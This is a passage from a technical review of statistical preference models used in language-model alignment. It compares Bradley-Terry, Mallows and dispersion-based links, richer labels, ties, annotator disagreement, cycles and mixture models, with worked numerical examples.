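Suppose that the scaled rewards can be any numbers. The rescaled sigmoid then gives

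P(A over B) = σ(c(x)(r_A − r_B)) = σ(c(x)r_A − c(x)r_B).

The right-hand side is a Bradley-Terry model with rewards c(x)r_A and c(x)r_B. An ordinary reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it can already produce these rewards. The factor c(x) therefore adds no new pairwise probabilities.

It also follows that we can't determine c(x) from the labels. This is the same ambiguity as between reward gaps and noise, since c(x) is the inverse of the noise scale τ. More labels would help us estimate the product of c(x) and the reward gap, but not either one separately.

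In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give each prompt its own noise scale, q(x) = 1/c(x), and point out the same ambiguity. A φ of 0.5 corresponds to 0.72 times the standard Bradley-Terry noise, and a φ of 0.9 to 4.7 times. In an example with simulated judges from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the judges' noise lowers their accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

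With free rewards, then, the rescaled sigmoid still cannot separate disagreement about the cities from equal quality.

### Uses of a separate factor

A dataset with one label per prompt contains no direct evidence of how often people disagree about that prompt. The developer may have other evidence, such as repeated labels for similar prompts. Chen and colleagues compute a proxy for −log φ(x) from the language model's uncertainty about its next token. Setting c(x) from such a source adds information that the training labels lack, and the result depends on how well the source measures disagreement.

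A separate factor can also share information between pairs. One neural network produces the rewards for all prompts, so in practice they are not completely free. Suppose the network assigns one unit of scaled reward to correcting a factual error, whatever the prompt. If judges prefer the corrected response 73% of the time for one prompt and 62% for another, c(x) must be half as large for the second prompt. This inference assumes that the correction is worth the same for both prompts. If that holds for a whole class of prompts, many labels can contribute to one estimate of c(x), and the estimate can extend to prompts with hardly any labels.

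The split also matters when a developer trains on the scaled reward alone. To fit labels that favour A by 4 to 1, the gap in scaled reward must be 0.69 if c(x) is 2 and 2.77 if c(x) is 0.5. In DPO, this works like giving each prompt its own β.

### Ranks as rewards

Neighbours in the central ranking are always exactly one place apart, which gives the scaled reward a fixed unit and allows the labels to determine φ. For example, if judges prefer the higher of two neighbours 80% of the time, c(x) must be log 4, or 1.39, and φ must be 0.5.

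The drawback is that equal spacing rules out many patterns of preference. Take two equally good answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 2 and −2 give a probability of 0.50 for A over B and 0.98 for either of them over C. A Mallows model has to put A and B in some order, say A, B, C. Then A and B are neighbours, and so are B and C. With three responses, every version of the model in the previous section gives both pairs the same probability. Fitting each link function by maximum likelihood, with equally many labels for each pair, produces these values:

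| | Bradley-Terry | Rescaled sigmoid | Kendall | Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.500 | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.821 |
| B over C | 0.982 | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.821 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.933 | 0.915 | 0.821 |
| Fitted φ | none | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

All three Mallows links predict a preference of roughly 4 to 1 for the tied pair. They also predict that people prefer the wrong answer to B about 20% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

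The central ranking in a Mallows model has no ties, so opinion can divide about evenly between two adjacent items only if φ is close to 1, which means that people's rankings are almost random. The model attributes an even split to disagreement only because it assumes that no two items are equally good.

A longer list of responses loosens the restriction. If 39 other responses lie between B and C, their rank gap is 40, and the rescaled sigmoid with c(x) = 0.1 gives 0.525 for A over B and 0.982 for B over C. But φ is then 0.95, which would normally suggest great disagreement, even though almost everyone rejects the wrong answer.

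φ depends on how finely the list of responses divides the range of quality. Inserting one new response between each pair of neighbours doubles every existing rank gap. φ then has to rise to its square root, for example from 0.25 to 0.5, for the rescaled sigmoid to give the same probabilities as before. Values of φ for two prompts are therefore comparable only if their lists of responses are comparable, and nobody has such lists for open-ended text.

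Chen and colleagues do not use ranks when they train a language model, because finding the central ranking is computationally hard. They replace the negative rank with the reward implied by the language model's own probabilities, which can take any value. These rewards are not equally spaced as ranks are, so they lack the fixed unit that allowed the labels to determine φ. The Spearman Mallows model therefore becomes a Bradley-Terry model with a factor that has to come from something other than the labels. Chen and colleagues describe this version as DPO with an added scaling for each prompt.

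### The Kendall link near zero and in the tail

The Kendall link does not reduce to Bradley-Terry in this way, because φ changes its shape as well as its scale. Since training replaces ranks with real-valued rewards, the formula

P(A over B) = (s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s+1)) − s/(1 − φ^s)

has to work for gaps s that are not whole numbers. Near zero, this causes a problem. As s shrinks towards zero from above, the first term tends to 1/(1 − φ). In the second term, φ^s equals e^(s log φ), which is approximately 1 + s log φ, so s/(1 − φ^s) tends to −1/log φ. The probability therefore tends to

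1/(1 − φ) + 1/log φ,

and not to one half. Approaching zero from below gives 1 minus this value. The link function jumps from one to the other:

| φ | Just below a gap of 0 | Just above a gap of 0 | At a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.491 | 0.509 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.323 | 0.677 | 0.909 |
| 0.05 | 0.281 | 0.719 | 0.952 |

The link can't produce any probability inside the jump except 0.5, which Chen and colleagues' version of the formula gives when the gap is exactly zero. It therefore can't represent near-ties, and the problem is worst for prompts on which people agree. Suppose the responses to "1 + 1 = ?" include "2", "Two" and "3". A low φ is appropriate because almost everyone rejects "3". But at φ = 0.05, a value Chen and colleagues used in a small simulated experiment, the model must predict that at least 72% of judges favour one of the two correct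 answers over the other.

Mallows-DPO points out the discontinuity and proposes two ways to smooth it. The first replaces the whole link with the matched sigmoid, σ(−log φ × s). This restores near-ties, but it only rescales the sigmoid, so with unconstrained rewards it adds nothing to Bradley-Terry. The second replaces only the part around zero with a cubic curve, for example between gaps of −0.1 and 0.1. At φ = 0.5, this curve has to rise from 0.431 to 0.569 to meet the link at both ends, so on average it is about six times as steep as the link just outside the interval. This allows near-ties, but only within a very narrow range of gaps.

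The Kendall link also differs from the sigmoid at large gaps. When s is large, 1/(1 − φ^s) is approximately 1 + φ^s, and the same approximation works for s + 1. Substituting both gives the probability that a judge prefers the lower response:

1 − P(A over B) ≈ sφ^s − (s + 1)φ^(s+1) = φ^s(s(1 − φ) − φ).

Under the matched sigmoid, this probability is about φ^s. The Kendall link multiplies it by s(1 − φ) − φ, which grows with the gap. At φ = 0.5, the factor is 4.5 for a gap of 10 and 9.5 for a gap of 20. A label that contradicts a large gap is therefore more likely under the Kendall link, although such labels are rare under both.

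The Kendall link has a different shape from the Bradley-Terry link, so labels could reveal φ even when the gaps are free. Suppose people prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that they prefer A to C must then be 0.80. Under the Kendall link, with the two gaps adjusted to fit, it is 0.70 at φ = 0.2, 0.76 at φ = 0.5 and 0.80 at φ = 0.9. Enough labels on all three pairs could therefore distinguish a low φ from a high one. A single pair per prompt cannot, because many values of φ can reproduce its probability with a suitable gap.

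In the Mallows-RMJ model, the jump is even larger, from φ/(1 + φ) to 1/(1 + φ), and the link is flat on either side. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change the preference probabilities, so rewards and dispersion cannot be confused. If 80% of judges prefer the higher-ranked response in every pair, φ is 0.25. However, a step function provides no useful gradient for training, so Tang and Feng replace it with a sigmoid, which makes the size of the reward gap matter again.

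### Fixing the scale with richer labels

If ordinary preference labels can't separate a prompt's noise from its reward gaps, other kinds of label might. Khorasani and colleagues use two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. They convert each strength into a margin, subtract it from the reward gap, and divide the result by the noise scale:

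score = (r_chosen − r_rejected − margin) / q(x).

Without margins, doubling every reward gap and the noise scale q(x) leaves every score (the input to the sigmoid) unchanged. With margins in known units, the same doubling may change the scores. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B with a margin of 1 and another with a margin of 2. Their scores differ by exactly 1/q(x), whatever the rewards are, so the difference determines q(x).

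Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scores determine q(x) unless the margins are differences between fixed numbers attached to the responses. With margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, the scores don't determine q(x), because assigning 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C produces all three margins, and those numbers could be absorbed into the rewards. If the last margin were 1 instead of 2, the scores would determine q(x).

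This theorem assumes the scores are known, but real labels record only a choice and its strength. Most prompts in the training data have just one pair of responses, and a single comparison cannot identify a prompt's noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit one small network that predicts q(x) from features of the prompt. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot language models, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then provides reward gaps for the group it was not trained on. The network learns larger values of q(x) for prompts where these gaps tend to fall short of the margins, and smaller values where they tend to exceed them. The values stay between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1. The final language model trains with these values held fixed.

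The fitted scale could reflect human disagreement, but also a hard task, an unclear prompt or a weakness of the pilots. Khorasani and colleagues prove that response length alone can distort it. In their construction, two prompts have the same margins and the same pilot reward gap per token, but the prompt whose responses vary more in length gets the larger q(x). Dividing each response's reward by its number of tokens removes this effect.

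In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, with another reward model as the judge, the length-corrected version won 65.3% of comparisons against DPO on 800 prompts. An otherwise identical method with q(x) fixed at 1 won 56.6%. When the two were compared directly, the version with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the learned scale helped training, although it comes from one random seed. The method also takes extra work because it requires five pilots. The experiment did not compare q(x) with disagreement between annotators, so the gain doesn't establish that the network had learned to predict that disagreement.

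*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale with labels for individual responses. In its model, a response's reward is normally distributed with its own mean and standard deviation. Each response receives two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes them 84% and 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes them 69% and 31% of the time also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because each response has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation.

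Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generate them by applying cut-offs to scores from another reward model or a language-model judge. Because a response with a fixed score always falls on the same side of a cut-off, these labels can give rewards a common unit but are not direct evidence of how much people disagree. Fang and colleagues report better results than their baselines on four datasets with divided annotators. They say an earlier Gaussian reward model without such labels performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

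### Spread that varies by response, pair or label

A separate standard deviation for each response, unlike a single factor for each prompt, allows patterns of pairwise probabilities that no Bradley-Terry model can match. Let A, B and C have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1. B might be a joke that some people love and others hate. The normal model divides each difference in means by the combined standard deviation, which gives 0.62 for A over B, 0.62 for B over C, and 0.92 for A over C. Given the same probabilities for A over B and B over C, Bradley-Terry would give only 0.73 for A over C. A model with one φ per prompt cannot represent that opinions differ about B in particular. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise treats rewards as distributions and derives Bradley-Terry as a special case.

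Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead give each pair of responses its own scaling parameter τ. The preference probability is σ((r_A − r_B)/τ), and the loss multiplies the log-probability by τ. Although τ divides the reward difference as a noise scale would, the method assigns a large τ to clear preferences and a small one to ambiguous ones, the opposite of how a noise scale would vary.

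If the true preference probability is p, the best reward gap is τ × log(p/(1 − p)), where τ is at a preset lower limit when people split fairly evenly and at a preset upper limit when most of them agree. With limits of 0.1 and 5 and a dividing line at a split of about 80 to 20, a pair that divides people 60 to 40 gets a reward gap of 0.04, compared with 0.41 under Bradley-Terry. A pair that divides them 90 to 10 gets 11.0, compared with 2.2.

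In training, p is unknown, so the method sets τ from the current reward gap. Between the limits, the τ that minimises the loss is proportional to the size of that gap, so it provides no independent evidence about how much people agree. Hong and colleagues also discard τ once they have learned the rewards. Without τ, the sigmoid of the gap is not a preference probability, since a gap of 11 would imply near-certainty for a pair on which one person in ten disagrees. They report better policies in robotic control and text generation, but their method is better seen as a way to stretch rewards for training than as a model of how people choose.

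*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) treats the strength of preference as random. Each label has its own sensitivity β, drawn from a learned distribution, and the pairwise probability is the average of σ(β × reward gap) over that distribution. MallowsPO also lets strength vary, because its factor c(x) multiplies the reward gap in the same place as β. *MixDPO* is therefore inaccurate about MallowsPO when it says that earlier methods, including dispersion-based ones, generally assume uniform strength. The factor c(x) is specific to a prompt, while the distribution of β is shared across the whole dataset, so MixDPO can learn that some labels are less decisive than others without identifying the prompts they come from.

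Averaging over β also changes the shape of the link. If β is 0.5 for half the labels and 1.5 for the rest, a gap of 4 gives a preference probability of 0.94, compared with 0.98 when β is fixed at 1. When β follows a Gamma distribution, one of the two families that Imai and colleagues use, the chance that a judge prefers the lower-scored response eventually falls as a power of the gap instead of exponentially. Like the Kendall link, averaging makes labels that contradict a large gap less surprising, but it doesn't introduce a jump at zero.

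Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points over DPO with Pythia-2.8B, and the largest gains where they inferred the most varied preferences. Khorasani and colleagues found no such advantage for one version of MixDPO on HelpSteer3. It won 49.4% of comparisons against DPO with a 1B model and 48.1% with an 8B model, both within the margin of error of 50%. The benefit may depend on the data or the settings, since Imai and colleagues did not use HelpSteer3 and Khorasani and colleagues did not retune the method exhaustively.

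## Testing which model fits human preference data

A preference formula can help train a good language model and still predict people's choices badly. Testing the formula itself means checking its predictions against human labels. This requires several judges for each pair and at least three responses to each prompt, which most preference datasets lack.

### A test with three responses

The Bradley-Terry and Mallows models make different predictions only when judges compare at least three responses. With a single pair, each model can match any preference probability, so labels from more judges cannot show which model fits better.

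Suppose that two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and the central ranking is A, B, C. The models then predict different results for A against C:

| Model | Reasoning | P(A over C) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | odds of 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Kendall Mallows | φ = 0.5, rank gap of 2 | 0.76 |
| Mallows-RMJ | same probability for every pair | 0.67 |

The rescaled sigmoid of the Spearman Mallows model also gives 0.80, so this test can't distinguish it from Bradley-Terry.

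With n labels on A against C, the standard error of the observed proportion is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). At 440 labels this is 0.019, half the difference between the Bradley-Terry and Kendall predictions. By the same standard, separating Bradley-Terry from Mallows-RMJ takes 36 labels. These figures treat the probabilities for the other two pairs as known. If researchers have to estimate all three probabilities from equal numbers of labels, separating Bradley-Terry from Kendall takes about 1,080 labels on each pair. Even then, the chance of a statistically significant result is only about even, because the expected difference is just two standard errors.

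Hardly anyone would collect so many labels for one prompt, so a realistic test has to combine prompts. Simply averaging across them can give the wrong answer. Suppose judges follow Bradley-Terry exactly, but responses A, B and C are equally good on half the prompts, while on the other half A beats B and B beats C by 5 to 1. The average preference rates are 0.67 for A over B, 0.67 for B over C, and 0.73 for A over C. Given the first two rates, Bradley-Terry predicts 0.80 for the third, so the averages would count against the model even though it holds for every prompt. The analysis must therefore let reward gaps differ between prompts, for example by estimating their distribution.

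Researchers also need labels separate from the test labels to decide which responses are A, B and C. Choosing the order from the test labels makes preferences look stronger than they are. For example, when three judges compare two equally good responses, the majority's average share is 75%.

The Kendall prediction of 0.76 assumes that no other response lies between A, B and C in the central ranking. With one response between A and B and another between B and C, φ has to be 0.66 to keep the two probabilities at two thirds, and the prediction for A over C rises to 0.78. A result between 0.76 and 0.80 is therefore hard to interpret. The Mallows-RMJ prediction does not change with the number of responses in between.

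Results are easier to interpret when neighbouring pairs have unequal probabilities. If judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they prefer A to C 86% of the time. If the ranking contains only these three responses, none of the Mallows links fits, because each gives both neighbouring pairs the same probability. If three or four unlisted responses rank between B and C, the Kendall model could fit, but Mallows-RMJ still could not.

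### Predictions on held-out labels

Checking calibration requires less data, because researchers can pool pairs from many prompts. They set aside some labels, fit a model to the rest, and group the held-out pairs by predicted probability. Where the model predicts 0.80, about 80% of the labels should favour the higher-scored response. This also tests whether that share grows with the reward gap. Bradley-Terry predicts a steady rise towards 1, whereas Mallows-RMJ predicts the same share at every gap.

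The labels must come from individual judges. If each judge prefers A with probability 0.73, a majority of three prefers A with probability 0.82, so a model that fits majority votes well is overconfident about individuals.

A model can also be well calibrated on average and wrong for most prompts. Suppose it predicts 0.73 for a set of pairs, but judges agree 62% of the time on half of them and 84% on the rest, so the errors cancel. Researchers could detect these errors by checking calibration separately for kinds of prompt chosen in advance, such as arithmetic and travel advice. Consistent overconfidence on one kind would suggest that dispersion varies, though a better Bradley-Terry reward model could also correct it, since rewards that are free to vary can absorb the difference in dispersion.

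Held-out likelihood compares the models by their average loss, −log(probability), on new labels. Link functions differ little on this measure. If the Kendall model is true in the three-response example, predicting 0.80 instead of 0.76 for A over C raises the loss by 0.004 per label, while random guessing has a total loss of 0.693 per label. Random variation between training runs could easily hide that difference. The most informative test would train on A against B and B against C, then predict A against C.

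### Comparisons on human rankings

Direct comparisons of these models on human data mostly use rankings of things other than text. A standard dataset contains 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Feng and Tang turned these rankings into choices by assuming that each person would pick their highest-ranked sushi from any set offered. They fitted models to the choices of 4,000 people and predicted those of the other 1,000. They trained on choices from the full set of ten, or from that set and two sets of six, and tested on choices from all pairs or from all sets of two or more.

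Mallows-RMJ generally predicted the held-out choices better than the Kendall Mallows and Plackett-Luce models, whether Feng and Tang fitted one population or a mixture of up to 15 clusters. This is good evidence that Mallows-RMJ generalises well from a few large sets to unfamiliar small ones. It is weaker evidence about pairwise preferences, because Feng and Tang had to infer Plackett-Luce's pairwise preferences from favourites. The Kendall result also depends on a fitting heuristic that Feng and Tang prove can fail to recover the true parameters even from unlimited data, and the Kendall model's predictions varied widely with arbitrary choices in the fitting. The same data allow a more direct test, since 5,000 complete rankings provide 5,000 labels for every pair, enough for the three-response test.

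Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, report the opposite order for Kendall Mallows and Plackett-Luce. They also tested their own model, contextual repeated selection (CRS), which fills a ranking from the top like Plackett-Luce but lets an item's chances depend on which others remain. These are some of their held-out losses per ranking, where lower is better:

| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Kendall Mallows | CRS, largest version |
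|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 22.23 | 13.47 |
| Votes, Dublin North | 8.36 | 11.65 | 7.59 |
| Votes, Dublin West | 6.36 | 7.21 | 5.86 |
| Votes, Meath | 8.46 | 11.85 | 7.56 |

Plackett-Luce beat Kendall Mallows on all eight datasets or collections in the study, but the Mallows figures can't be right as a measure of the model. A Mallows model with φ = 1 gives all rankings the same probability, which for ten sushi produces a loss of log(10!), or 15.10, so a properly fitted model should not score much worse. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their Mallows fit did worse than the uniform distribution. They chose the central ranking with a greedy approximation because finding the best one is generally NP-hard, as Vitelli and colleagues also note. A poor central ranking can't explain the whole failure, though, since φ = 1 gives the uniform distribution whatever the central ranking is.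 The error was probably in fitting φ or calculating the likelihood.

On the sushi dataset, Plackett-Luce improves on uniform guessing by 0.86 and CRS improves on it by 1.63, so Plackett-Luce misses much of what is predictable in people's rankings.

*Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) cites an earlier potato-ranking example in which Mallows estimated the consensus more accurately than Plackett-Luce, and it reports a similar result from its own comparison of Mallows and Plackett-Luce mixtures. Which model performs better thus depends on the data, the distance, the fitting method and the measure of success. None of these results settles which link function suits people's choices between pieces of text.

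### How much annotators disagree about responses

For language-model responses, the best evidence on agreement comes from datasets that keep every annotator's label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could also call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored both responses from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was stronger than slight. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

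These rates don't show that agreement varies between pairs. If every pair had a true preference probability of 0.88 and there were no ties, four independent judges would not be unanimous on 40% of pairs. The strength of the preferences is more informative. Small random errors are a poor explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

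Zhang and colleagues then read samples of diverging pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects personal preferences, not mistakes. For example, annotators disagreed over a 356-word and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Their categories of disagreement are plausible, but they come from reading the responses, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset (κ of about 0.59). Asking the same annotators again some weeks later would be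 a stronger test, since tastes, unlike random errors, should persist.

Some of these causes, such as length and format, are differences between two particular responses, so a single dispersion parameter φ for each prompt can't represent their effect. Two answers of similar length to the necklace question, for example, might divide people much less. Other disagreements come from the prompt itself. Zhang and colleagues used a trained model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real conversations. On inspection, 21 of them raised the question of whether to comply or refuse, and eight were underspecified.

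Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Bradley-Terry reward models detect disagreement. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, using either majority votes or every individual label, and measured how well a small reward gap identified strongly diverging pairs in 500 held-out examples. Each model's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree, so guessing scores 0.5.

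| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance at identifying which pairs divide people. Training on all labels made them less confident overall, lowering the average probability for the preferred response on high-agreement MultiPref pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, but didn't help them identify divisive pairs. The model that predicts a mean and a variance detected some disagreement and was as accurate as Bradley-Terry, choosing the preferred response 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

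This failure lies in the fitted reward models, since the sigmoid can represent an even split with a reward gap of zero. A Mallows link wouldn't automatically do better, because a network would still have to learn to predict disagreement from the text. The mean-and-variance model shows that some of this can be learned, though 0.6 is far from reliable detection. That model also had more information to learn from, because its training used ties and the strength of each preference.

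### Labels that models produce

Many preference datasets contain no human judgements. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies use a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then keep only the best and the worst. Because the reward model gives each response a fixed score, its preferences can't form cycles, and it always labels a given pair the same way, so every preference probability is 0 or 1. Discarding the middle responses also removes the third response that the test requires. A link function that fits these labels well describes the reward model, and people may choose differently.

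Language models used as judges can pick a winner even when people disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Replacing people with this judge would remove most of the signs of disagreement that a dispersion parameter is supposed to capture. When annotators disagreed over whether to comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

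### Ties

People often decline to choose between two responses. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, found ties in 29.4% of a set of human-judged conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scores the responses, 17.0% of pairs had equal scores. That figure depends on how finely GPT-4 scored, so it doesn't show how often people see no difference.

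Neither Bradley-Terry nor the Mallows models include a tie as an outcome. Guo and colleagues adapt an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967, in which a response has to beat the other by a margin α to win:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B − α),

and the probability left over after both possible wins is the probability of a tie. With α = 0.5, the setting in most of their experiments, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time, and at a reward gap of 2 this falls to 11%. Since ties are most likely at a gap of zero, α would have to be at least 0.61 to produce the 29.4% in the Chatbot Arena data. When Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on human Chatbot Arena labels with 17% ties, their method predicted held-out preferences correctly 78.5% of the time, against 76.3% for DPO. Without ties in the training data it scored 76.8%, slightly below DPO's 77.5%.

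Recording ties helps distinguish equal quality from divided opinion, the problem that motivated MallowsPO. If two answers are equally good, many judges will call a tie. If people like different cities, most will pick one. Christiano and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each answer, which loses this information because 100 ties and an even split of 100 votes produce the same total.

### Groups hidden in pooled labels

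If 60% of people always prefer A to B and the other 40% always prefer B, the pooled labels look as if everyone shared a reward gap of 0.41. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption behind such pooling, which is that the preference probability describes the whole population and each annotator's label is a random draw from it. The source of the split doesn't matter for predicting the next label, but it matters to users because a developer who always provides A gives 40% of them the response they like less.

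A third response can make the three-response test misleading. Let the larger group rank A, B, C and the smaller one C, B, A. All three pairs then split 60 to 40. Bradley-Terry predicts 0.69 for A over C and the Kendall model 0.66, while Mallows-RMJ fits perfectly with φ = 0.67. The labels would seem to show one population with a constant error rate, although nobody made an error. Complete rankings reveal the difference:

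| Ranking | Two groups | Mallows-RMJ, φ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.600 | 0.284 |
| C, B, A | 0.400 | 0.084 |
| the other four together | 0 | 0.632 |

Raheja and Pochhi report a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, if half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone ranked at random. Full rankings would show that B always comes second. So would labels from the same annotator on all three pairs, if the dataset records who gave each label.

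### Cycles

Groups can also produce a majority cycle. If a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The population has no majority order even though each person's preferences are consistent. Bradley-Terry and all three Mallows models always produce a transitive order, so none of them can fit these preferences. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a probability of 0.50 for each pair.

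Evidence for such cycles must come from proportions rather than individual labels, which can form a cycle by chance. If judges follow Bradley-Terry with probabilities of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80, and a different judge labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 18% of the time. A test must therefore check whether the underlying probabilities violate a transitivity condition. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) addresses how to test this condition formally. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the majority for A over C to be at least as large as each of the other two majorities. Bradley-Terry and the Mallows models satisfy both conditions, with Mallows-RMJ exactly at the limit of the strong one.

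*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong transitivity in choices made by language models. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose between outcomes from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The violations were larger than noise around one ranking would produce, and they remained in every combination of model and dataset after controls for system prompt wording, option order and option labels. This matters for anyone who uses language models as judges, but it isn't evidence about people. The paper's claim that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity is too broad. It holds for models with independent, identically distributed noise, but the three groups above also form a random utility model and produce a cycle.

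The case for cycles in human judgements rests more on argument than on counts. Raheja and Pochhi explain cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, A might beat B on accuracy, B beat C on tone, and C beat A on length. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) illustrates a cycle with a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and cites older experiments on intransitive choice. This shows that cycles are possible, but not that they are common enough in preference data to justify a more complex model.

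### General preference models and mixtures

A general preference model drops the single reward. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, describe the usual form, in which a neural network takes both responses and produces a pairwise score U:

P(B over A) = σ(U(A, B)).

If U equals r_B − r_A, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise it can represent cyclic preferences, and two numbers per response are enough to do so. For example, if A, B and C are two-dimensional unit vectors at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the score for one response over another is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability σ(0.87), or about 0.70.

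Koriyama and Liang also measure how far preferences depart from any reward model. Take U to be the log-odds of each preference, find the closest Bradley-Terry model, and record its largest error. When A beats B and B beats C by 2 to 1, the measure gives:

| Result for A against C | Departure from Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| 0.80, as Bradley-Terry predicts | 0 |
| 0.76, as the Kendall model predicts | 0.07 |
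| 0.67, as Mallows-RMJ predicts | 0.23 |
| 0.33, a full cycle | 0.69 |

If no single reward explains people's preferences, there may be no best response. Nash learning from human feedback therefore looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For a symmetrical cycle of three responses, that means giving each one a third of the time. Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences depart only slightly from a single-reward model, both Nash learning and their own method stay close to ordinary RLHF. A developer who measured only a small departure would therefore have little reason to add the complexity of either method.

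A general preference model still can't separate the 60 and 40 per cent groups, because it also predicts one probability per pair. A mixture model can, by giving each group its own rewards or its own central ranking. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and refitting each group's model. Feng and Tang point out that with enough groups, each having a φ near 0, a Mallows mixture can approximate any distribution over rankings. This flexibility makes mixtures a natural way to model disagreement, but it also means that a good fit doesn't prove that the groups exist. Seshadri and colleagues note that mixtures are often hard to learn. With one anonymous label per pair, the data can't identify the groups.

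### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a developer may not need accurate probabilities, because a reward model can be useful if it ranks responses correctly, even if people don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper attributes randomness to annotators' biases towards particular responses. Under this interpretation, the formula makes the strong assumption that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair.

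Only the order of the rewards matters when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, since any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the choice unchanged. The size of the gaps between rewards also matters in training that balances reward against staying close to a reference model. The solution Raheja and Pochhi give for this kind of training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). If two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model produces the higher-reward one 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. The choice of link function therefore affects the trained model, because it helps determine the size of the gap.

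Whether Bradley-Terry finds the right order also depends on which pairs people label. If they compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their number of wins. Under any of the Mallows link functions, a response higher in the central ranking is at least as likely as a lower one to beat any other response, so with enough labels Bradley-Terry recovers the central ranking even though its formula for the preference probabilities is wrong.

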